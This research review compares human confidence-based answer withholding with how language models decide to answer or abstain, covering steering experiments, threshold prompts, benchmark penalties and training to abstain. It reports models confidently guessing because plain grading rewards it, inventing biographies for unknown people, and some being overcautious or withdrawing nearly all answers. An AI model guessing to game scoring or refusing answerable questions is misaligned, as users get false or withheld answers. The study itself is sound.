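Kumaran and colleagues report two sets of areas. For the calibration questions, their description of how they corrected the probabilities gives .90 for GPT-4o, .81 for Gemma, .83 for DeepSeek and .89 for Qwen. For the test questions, a supplementary table gives .75, .63, .68 and .70, in the same order. Each set had 1,000 questions from the same benchmark, so chance can't explain such large gaps. One possible explanation is that the higher figures cover all four options of each question. A model would then get credit for giving a wrong option such as "Golden Gate" a low probability, which doesn't help it judge the answer it chose.

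The lower figures are more believable, because the paper elsewhere gives .62 for Gemma and a later study of similar models found areas between .62 and .80. From them we can estimate how accurate each model would have been if it had answered the same number of questions but had always kept the answers it was most confident in. The estimate assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers each follow a normal curve, and that the two curves are equally wide, as in Higham's method. The students' area is calculated from their gamma correlation of .68, which leaves out ties.

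| | Type-2 area | Actual accuracy in free report (%) | Accuracy if it had kept its most confident answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .75 | 69 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .63 | 57 | 60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | .68 | 77 | 86 |
| Qwen 80B | .70 | 71 | 78 |
| Students, 1996 | .84 | 84 | 85 |

The students were about as accurate as their confidence allowed. GPT-4o was 13 points less accurate than its confidence allowed, so its main problem seems to have been control. With the higher area of .90, the gap would be larger, because GPT-4o could have reached about 94%. Gemma's main problem was monitoring, because it would have been right only 60% of the time even if it had followed its confidence perfectly.

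"Control" covers more than one possibility, though. The model may have ignored its confidence or followed another internal signal that the probabilities only partly capture. For Gemma, confidence from the probabilities separated answered from withheld questions with an area under the ROC curve of .68, and adding stated confidence raised this only to .72. For the students, a reported answer had higher confidence than a withheld one about 96% of the time, excluding ties. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered predicted its later abstentions better than the two confidence measures combined, but Kumaran and colleagues could not identify the extra information.

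Hidden knowledge of the right answer apparently did not influence Gemma's decisions to abstain. The experimenters trained a simple classifier to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and the classifier did little better than chance (.59). Any information it captured beyond the two measures of confidence did not help to predict abstention. In this respect Gemma resembled the students who answered deceptive questions.

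### Changing a model's confidence

All this evidence is correlational, so in their third experiment Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. The experimenters took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, it had strongly favored its best answer over abstaining, and on the other 25 it had favored that answer only slightly or not at all. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. Adding the result to Gemma's activations on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

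Across 500 questions, Gemma abstained on about 28% without any change to its confidence, on 66.5% when the experimenters lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could. From the lowest confidence to the highest, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, while quantity rose from about 20% to 50%. Making Gemma more cautious thus removed right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, as one would expect of a model with poor monitoring.

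Whether the experimenters changed Gemma's confidence is less clear. They chose their two groups of questions by comparing the probability of Gemma's best answer with that of the fifth option, abstaining, so they may only have found how to make Gemma choose that option more or less often. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the fifth option and the others, and 26% to a change in the rule Gemma applied. This doesn't settle the question, because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a shift of probability towards the fifth option is nearly the same thing as abstaining.

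Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, partly met this objection in an experiment with a newer model, Gemma 4. This time the activations came from after the model had answered the question but before it learned that it could abstain. Kumaran took the difference in activations between answers the model had stated high and low confidence in, and removed the part shared with the difference between high- and low-probability answers. Pushing the model towards low stated confidence still made it abstain more often. Pushing it the other way had less effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. This is better evidence that something like confidence affects the decision to abstain, at least in one model.

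### Telling a model how sure to be

The fourth experiment by Kumaran and colleagues resembles changing the payoffs for students, except that the experimenters gave the models an explicit report criterion. They instructed each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if the estimate was above a set percentage, and otherwise to ask for help. They varied this percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

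All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence in the earlier forced test still predicted which questions they would skip. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects. But none applied the threshold exactly. With 80% confidence, a model that did so would always answer when the threshold was below 80% and never when it was higher. The table shows what the experimenters' fitted equations imply for an answer with 80% confidence.

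| | Threshold at which the model abstains half the time (%) | Rise in the threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 | 46 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76 | 109 |
| Qwen 80B | 67 | 81 |
| Exact use of the threshold | 80 | 0 |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it withheld about half of the answers in which its confidence was 80%. DeepSeek is close to the ideal in the first column, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as nearly matching the benchmark for a well-calibrated model. That result is less impressive given the second column, because even moving the threshold across the whole scale would not have raised DeepSeek's abstention rate from 20% to 80%.

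Some of this softness may come from how confidence was measured. The experimenters used corrected probabilities from the forced test, which may have differed from the model's internal confidence. Students' ratings also measure how sure they feel imperfectly, yet a single threshold matched 92% of their decisions in 1996.

Stricter thresholds also bought little accuracy. GPT-4o's rose by only about 1 point for each 10-point rise in the threshold.

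How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters had another model rewrite the prompt in 20 ways and used the version that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but users who word the instructions differently may get very different behavior.

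More elaborate instructions can help a little. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that prompts the model to question its own answer before committing to it. Eleven models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. With a threshold of .90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and their accuracy was 2.9 points higher than when they reasoned step by step and had to answer everything. Accuracy rose for all eleven models. Wrong answers fell by 4.2 per 100 questions. Since the models withheld 12.4 answers per 100, right answers must have fallen by about 8, or roughly two for every wrong answer avoided.

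### What stated confidence measures

In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the models also rated each forced answer in words, choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with a type-2 area between .53 and .60 (chance is .50). But they helped predict which questions a model would skip, even after the experimenters controlled for the probabilities. For Gemma, they predicted abstention better than the probabilities did.

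Kumaran followed this up with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then saw its own answer and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". This procedure was cleaner than the earlier one because the answer couldn't change between the two stages and the prompt didn't need a fifth option.

Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The type-2 area was on average .16 higher for the decision than for correctness. When confidence was taken from the probabilities instead, the two areas were about equal. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, and that users should not read it simply as the chance that the answer is right.

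People's confidence also predicts their decisions to answer more closely than it predicts their accuracy. Kumaran writes that studies of humans typically don't compare these two relationships on the same answers, but Koriat and Goldsmith did in 1996. The gap in type-2 area, leaving out ties, was about .12 for their students who took the recognition test. Such a gap is unsurprising, because if someone reports every answer above a certain confidence, her confidence will predict her decisions almost perfectly, however poorly it predicts her accuracy.

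Kumaran tries to get around this problem. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the probabilities were the best available guide to correctness. After Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with these probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median area of .64) but no longer predicted correctness (.49). So these models' ratings seem to contain something that affects what they report but is unrelated to correctness. This conclusion depends on the probabilities capturing nearly all of the model's evidence about its answer. Koriat and Goldsmith had no second measure of confidence, so it is unknown whether their students' ratings contained something similar.

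### Models that reason first

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's final probability is close to 1 and reflects little of the doubt that arose along the way. Stated confidence is then often the better measure, and in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities did.

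Kumaran tested four of these models (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B) on four sets of questions. Some were factual, and others were expert-level problems that required a written answer. In every set, every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, but only by 5 to 26 percentage points. The difference for the students in 1996 was about 50 points.

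On one of the hardest sets of questions, a model got only 7% right. No model abstained on more than 46% of any set, so this model must have given the user a wrong answer instead of abstaining on at least 47% of the questions.

### A test of twenty models

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's method to compare a larger set of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test has 524 items in six groups, which cover skills such as learning made-up words, understanding what other people believe and comparing numbers. In five of the groups, the model answers and then chooses "keep" or "withdraw". Cacioli's main measure is how much more often a model withdraws its wrong answers than its right ones.

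The twenty models behaved very differently:

| Pattern | Models | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kept nearly everything | Gemini 3 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Think | About 95% or more, right or wrong |
| Withdrew nearly everything | DeepSeek R1 | 1–9% |
| Withdrew wrong answers more often | Eight models, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Varied; wrong answers withdrawn 21 to 39 points more often |

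The other six models fitted none of these patterns consistently. DeepSeek R1 was the strangest. It got every item right in four of the groups and then withdrew almost all of its answers. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain this by itself, because Qwen 80B Think also reasons first and kept nearly all of its answers.

Keeping nearly every answer can be reasonable. Gemini 3 Flash got about 348 of 362 items (96%) right in the four groups that Cacioli scored simply as right or wrong. With equal gains and losses, the best confidence criterion is .50, and a model this accurate will seldom have an answer below it. Its 14 errors are also too few to show how well it could detect them, so a harder test would be more informative. On six deliberately misleading items, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong and kept them all.

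Small numbers of errors also make some of the impressive results unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only two errors when comparing numbers. It withdrew both of them and about 7% of its right answers, which gives a difference of 93 percentage points. Each model was given each item only once, and moving Cacioli's cutoffs by five points would change the pattern assigned to nine or ten of the models.

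Cacioli interprets the models that kept every answer as monitoring their answers without acting on the result, but the test can't establish this because it doesn't measure confidence separately in most of the groups. A model that kept its errors may have had no sign that they were errors. The experiment with Israeli schoolchildren had the same limitation.

In the sixth group, models had to decide before answering. They could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the questions directly, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers but doesn't use this to plan ahead. But a hint is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of being right, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was probably the best choice nearly every time. Other models may ask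 for help too readily. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when it is certain to lower their score.

The models' scores for correct answers and for withdrawing errors were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of .16 across models. This doesn't support Cacioli's description of the two rankings as largely inverted, which would mean that the models with the most correct answers were the worst at withdrawing their errors.

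### A finding that did not survive better scoring

To support the inverted ranking, the battery's paper cites an earlier signal detection result of Cacioli's that no longer holds. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven levels of output randomness, for 224,000 answers in all. The questions were open-ended, as in a recall test, and the paper measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Its early versions reported that ranking the models by correct answers gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how much their confidence revealed about correctness.

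A computer program had marked the answers, and it often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 of the answers and found that the program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, every model's score rose, by between 3 and 13 points. Mistral had seemed to know the least and to have the most informative confidence, but its type-2 area fell from .86 to .79, which put it third of the four models on that measure. The program had presumably marked many of Mistral's less confident right answers as wrong, which made low confidence look like a better sign of error than it was.

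In the July 2026 version, Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse relationship. The rank correlation is now −.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. With only four models, even −.80 could easily be due to chance.

Cacioli had already replaced the original measure, which was based on meta-d′ and so didn't suit open questions. The new measure is the percentage by which knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. It ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 to 30% for the basic version of Llama 3, and all four models scored lowest on questions about science and technology.

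The corrected type-2 areas were between .76 and .85, higher than those of the larger models that answered multiple-choice questions. The students' confidence was also more informative in recall than in recognition, and open questions may likewise separate what models know from what they don't more clearly than multiple-choice questions do. But the two formats were tested with different models and different questions, so confirming this would require testing the same models in both formats.

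## Do scoring rules teach language models to guess?

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so an abstention scores zero, just like a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods. If a model has any chance of being right, guessing raises its expected score. Because errors carry no penalty, the best report criterion under the payoff rule is zero. These tests let a model abstain, but they reward it for answering every question, as forced report requires.

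Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose between training methods and model versions, so versions that guess have an advantage. Students guess in exams too, but they also learn outside school that admitting ignorance can help. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

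### Errors from good training data

Scoring can explain why the errors persist. Kalai and colleagues use a separate, statistical argument to explain how they arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They prove that pretraining produces some errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

The proof connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training source with an equal number of random false ones, and sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

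error rate in the model's own writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements the model could make, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training source. For facts like birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. So if nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model will write false ones.

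Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. A model that imitates the source will also write about such people, and nearly all the dates it gives them will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors in at least 20% of its birthday statements. The exact theorem subtracts a term that shrinks as the training text grows. If δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million statements and 18% with a hundred million.

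The theorem is less informative about facts that appear often. Models have frequently invented references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details.

They call δ a measure of calibration, and conclude that a model that never errs must be badly calibrated. In this sense, "badly calibrated" means that the model writes differently from its training text, for example by writing "I don't know" where the text would give a date. Its confidence in its answers need not be wrong. Later training can teach a model to differ in this way, which is why OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

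### Charging for wrong answers

To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the payoff rule by starting from the criterion we want and working out the penalty that makes that criterion optimal.

For a target of .75, the penalty is .75/.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 75% sure, its expected score for answering is .75 − (.25 × 3), or 0, the same as for abstaining. At 90% confidence the expected score is .6, so the model should answer, while at 60% it is −.6, so the model should abstain.

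Suppose two models with equal knowledge take a 100-question test. Each has a good candidate answer for 60 questions, and 57 of these answers are right. Each has only a weak candidate for the other 40, and 8 of these are right. One model answers every question, and the other abstains on the 40 doubtful ones.

| | Always answers | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, withheld | 65, 35, 0 | 57, 3, 40 |
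| Coverage (%) | 100 | 60 |
| Quantity (%) | 65 | 57 |
| Accuracy (%) | 65 | 95 |
| Score with no penalty | 65 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −40 | 48 |

The model that always answers scores higher than the one that abstains on doubtful questions under plain grading, but much lower under the penalty. The ranking changes at a penalty of a quarter of a point per wrong answer, because guesses on the doubtful questions have a 20% chance of being right.

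*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Plain grading puts o4-mini ahead, although it was right on 21% of the questions it answered and GPT-5-mini was right on 43%. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing.

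These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini screened its answers well. If its answers didn't change between the two tests, it withheld about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. The students who took Koriat and Goldsmith's multiple-choice test withheld 76% and 26%. SimpleQA's questions are open, which probably makes screening easier, but GPT-5-mini still screened far better than GPT-4o did on the multiple-choice version.

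### Benchmarks that count errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and does neither for a refusal. This corresponds to a confidence target of .50. Net scores run from −100 to 100. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67.

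Ignoring partly correct answers, the share of wrong answers is quantity minus the net score. The table shows this share for three models that led on quantity at different times in 2026. The two older results, for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, come from earlier editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

| | Quantity (%) | Net score | Wrong (%) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
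| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 94 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 43 | 24 | 91 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 12 | 91 | 87 |

Accuracy rose by 26 points while coverage hardly changed, so the newer models made fewer errors mainly because they answered more questions correctly, not because they abstained more. The improvement is probably larger than 26 points, because only Fable 5.2 was tested on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

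Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest at 4%. The rate resembles Higham's false-alarm rate without a hit rate, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. In the latest results, a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%. It may be good at recognizing its errors, or it may just refuse most questions.

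The size of the penalty can determine which model scores higher. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro a quantity of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, against 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates imply about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions for Gemini and 33 for Claude. Gemini scores higher when each wrong answer loses one point, at about 14 against 10, but Claude scores higher when each loses three, at about −56 against −67.

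SimpleQA sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which is enough to calculate both accuracy and quantity, but people often quote only the share correct. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses questions that have no answer, such as those with a false premise. It tests whether a model can recognize such questions, not whether it withholds doubtful answers to answerable ones.

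### Putting the penalty in the prompt

Students who read that an error would cost ten shekels raised their criterion at once. Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models would respond similarly. They gave the models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a statement of the scoring rule. They also tried a simple screening method in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

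The table shows the check's effect when the prompt did not mention scoring. Coverage and accuracy come from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| | Quantity (%): before, after | Coverage (%): before, after | Accuracy (%): before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 99, 70 | 72, 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 93, 56 | 53, 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 96, 51 | 51, 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 67, 54 | 55, 63 |

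Checking for agreement made every model more accurate but lowered every model's quantity, so a developer who looked only at quantity would reject the check. With a one-point penalty, all four models scored higher with the check. Without the check, stating the penalty in the prompt also helped. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions, Grok 4's from 2 to 22, and Gemini's only from 43 to 46.

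The four models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at targets of .75 and .90, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Smaller models hardly respond to the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Kalai and colleagues' wording, raising the target from .50 to .90 reduced the models' abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. On average, no fixed level of confidence could explain a model's decisions on about one question in seven, such as declining to answer at a low target and then answering at a higher one.

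Other changes in wording had far larger effects. At a target of .75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from .50 to .90 still changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were responding to the target.

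The added line also made the models much too cautious at low targets. At a target of .50, they answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. Moon compared this with a cutoff applied outside the model, which released an answer only if the model's corrected estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the target. With this cutoff, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, so quantity was about 33% instead of 6%. However, Moon had corrected the estimates using marked answers to the same set of questions. When the correction came from one set and was applied to another, less familiar set, an outside cutoff of .75 did worse than refusing every question.

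Poor monitoring can't fully explain why the models ignored the target. In a further test, Moon told each model how likely its answer was to be right and asked it whether to give that answer. The 12 versions averaged .04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored .46 and .31, but they also barely adjusted to the target when they had to judge their own answers.

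### Can a penalty improve monitoring?

A penalty can raise a model's score by making it answer less, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the invented model that always answered now withholds 40 answers at random. It keeps about 39 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and with a penalty of 3 its score rises from −40 to −24. Its accuracy is still 65%. Withholding every answer would bring its score to zero, but it needs better resolution or more knowledge to score above zero.

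Under plain grading, better resolution doesn't improve a model's score, because the best policy is to answer every question, however good or bad the model's monitoring is. A penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to improve resolution, but results so far are mixed on whether training with penalties does improve it.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With a confidence target of t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and an abstention 0. The researchers varied how they compared answers, how many targets each question came with, and whether the penalty followed the stated target or stayed fixed. None of these changes consistently improved results. Each run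 used only 504 questions, so longer runs might have done better.

The other method left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers, using 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Terven and colleagues compared the copy's judgments with the original model's corrected confidence on the same candidate answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, with targets of .65 and .85.

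| | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's confidence | 20.2 | 77.0 | 15.6 |
| Trained judge | 30.9 | 85.5 | 26.4 |

Coverage and accuracy rose together. Lowering the criterion alone would have raised coverage but normally reduced accuracy, so the trained judge must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from teaching the judge which answers were right, not from penalizing the answering model. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the trained judge still did better than the original model's confidence but scored worse than it would have by refusing every question.

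Moon tried to train the decision to answer or abstain directly, by training OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to abstain whenever its corrected confidence fell below a stated target of .50 or .90. Afterwards the model answered 31% of the questions at a target of .50 but only 17% at .30, where it should have answered more. At .75 it answered 1%. It withheld about 95% of the right answers in which its original confidence had been above .75. Yet it answered more than 93% of the questions when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before them, so it had apparently learned to react to the particular wording of the prompt.

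Training on four targets worked better than training on two. With four, coverage fell steadily as the target rose, from 64% at .30 to 27% at .50 and 5% at .75. The same two-target training also helped another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its score at .75, a target it wasn't trained on, went from negative to positive.

Training a model for a single penalty may be easier than training it to follow whatever penalty the prompt states. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which one model trained on several stated penalties responded only weakly to them. Models trained for one penalty each did better than an external cutoff when the penalty for errors was high. Training can also go too far, and Che and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can produce a model that always abstains.

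### Objections and replies

Besides benchmarks, training on people's preferences between answers, which is common, may encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Moon's results fit this explanation. In all four families of models, training on preferences worsened calibration, increasing overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average. The share of right answers hardly changed, and neither did resolution, as measured by the type-2 area. Rescaling the probabilities corrected most of the loss of calibration.

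Nobody has yet tested directly whether changing how major benchmarks are scored would change the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues show that plain grading makes a useful check look bad, which is a reason to expect an effect but doesn't measure one. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and this lowered its quantity. Companies evidently give some weight to other measures. The *Nature* paper cites Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Plain grading does give models an incentive to guess, but how much of their guessing it explains is unknown.

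Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not solve the problem, because plain grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, and some questions have no answer to find.

They also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to follow stated targets in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Tests that leave the penalty unstated are closer to everyday use, but then someone has to decide how bad each error is, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the safe load of an elevator.

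Scoring every reply as right, wrong or withheld also leaves out vague answers. Kalai and colleagues mention that a model unsure of a date could answer "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", but a benchmark that accepts only the exact date gives no credit for this. A benchmark that accepted any true answer, however, would let a model avoid every penalty by answering "sometime in the last thousand years". To reward useful vagueness, the scoring would have to account for grain size as well as errors.

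## Which human reporting errors have counterparts in language models?

A person and a language model can make the same error for different reasons. If both are sure of a wrong answer, they behave alike, but they share a mechanism only if the same kind of internal signal produces the error in both. Researchers usually test this by changing the signal and seeing whether the answer or the confidence changes with it, but few of the experiments on models have done so.

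### Confidence that follows agreement

People feel surer of an answer when the considerations that come to mind agree, whether or not the answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar pattern in ten small open models. They trained each model to predict its chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

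The researchers compared each prediction with two numbers. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which is its real chance of being right. The other was its output consistency, or how far its probabilities were concentrated on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is .88. Its chance of being right is 97% if it favors the correct option and 1% if it favors a wrong one, but the consistency is the same in both cases.

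Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their real chance of being right (.04). After training, the correlation was .73, but part of the gain may have come from reading the estimate off the models' activations instead of asking the models for a number.

After training, the models' predictions tracked consistency more closely on some questions and accuracy more closely on others. On new medical topics, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated .94 with its consistency and .81 with its actual chance of being right. It often predicted success on questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were .84 with consistency and .99 with its chance of being right. But the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, so the model could have learned which kinds of sum it gets wrong. When models trained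 on arithmetic predicted their results in science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues connect this with a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The similarity may extend beyond behavior, since neither a person nor a model can compare an answer with the truth, and both may use agreement as a substitute. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody in these experiments made a model's answers more consistent and checked whether its confidence rose. "Agreement" also refers to different things here, namely agreement among several considerations in one person's mind and the spread of probabilities over a model's options.

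A model's confidence, too, reflects more than agreement among its answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. Six of the 17 errors matched all three extra answers, so checking for agreement would have missed them. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with type-2 areas of about .95 and .78. Three extra answers are a crude measure of agreement, and 17 errors are few, but stated confidence must have reflected something besides agreement.

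In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they know an answer. They asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. A model earned a point for a right answer and another for correctly saying whether it knew it. To train a model, they made many slightly altered copies of it and moved its weights towards the copies that scored best. They measured monitoring with Higham's d′, counting "yes, I know" as a report.

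| | Questions right (%) | Said it knew (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 93 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 82 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 51 | 51 | 1.02 |

Gemini's statements matched its results on 91% of the questions, the highest rate of any model, but mainly because nearly all its answers were right and nearly all its statements were claims to know the answer. Its d′ was the lowest of the three commercial models.

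The small Qwen model improved on a prompt that it had not seen in training and that allowed it to reply "I don't know". Judging from the published scores, its coverage seems to have fallen from about 75% to 63%, while its accuracy rose from 47% to 65%. Its quantity also rose, from 35% to 41%, so it had become better at answering questions as well as at withholding wrong answers.

The training also helped with other sets of questions and other languages. Yax and colleagues' work gives reason to suspect that consistency is what carried over, but Park and colleagues didn't measure consistency, so their results can't settle this. A model's d′ can rise even if it still misses the errors it makes every time. After training, the Qwen model was wrong on 30% of the questions it said it could answer.

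### Familiar names

Having recently seen a question's wording can make people feel they know the answer, even when it doesn't help them recall it. Familiar names seem to have a related effect on models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a 2026 study of how well models recognize people, reports that models refused less often as names became better known. Some models never refused, and invented a biography for anyone.

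The best evidence on how this works comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into simpler patterns, or features. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognized the person or thing in a question. By changing them, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't know and would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the features in a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to be a chatbot. The same features controlled refusals in the chatbot, so the later training had apparently reused an existing signal.

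In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, and traced more of the process. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known people and topics suppress them. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

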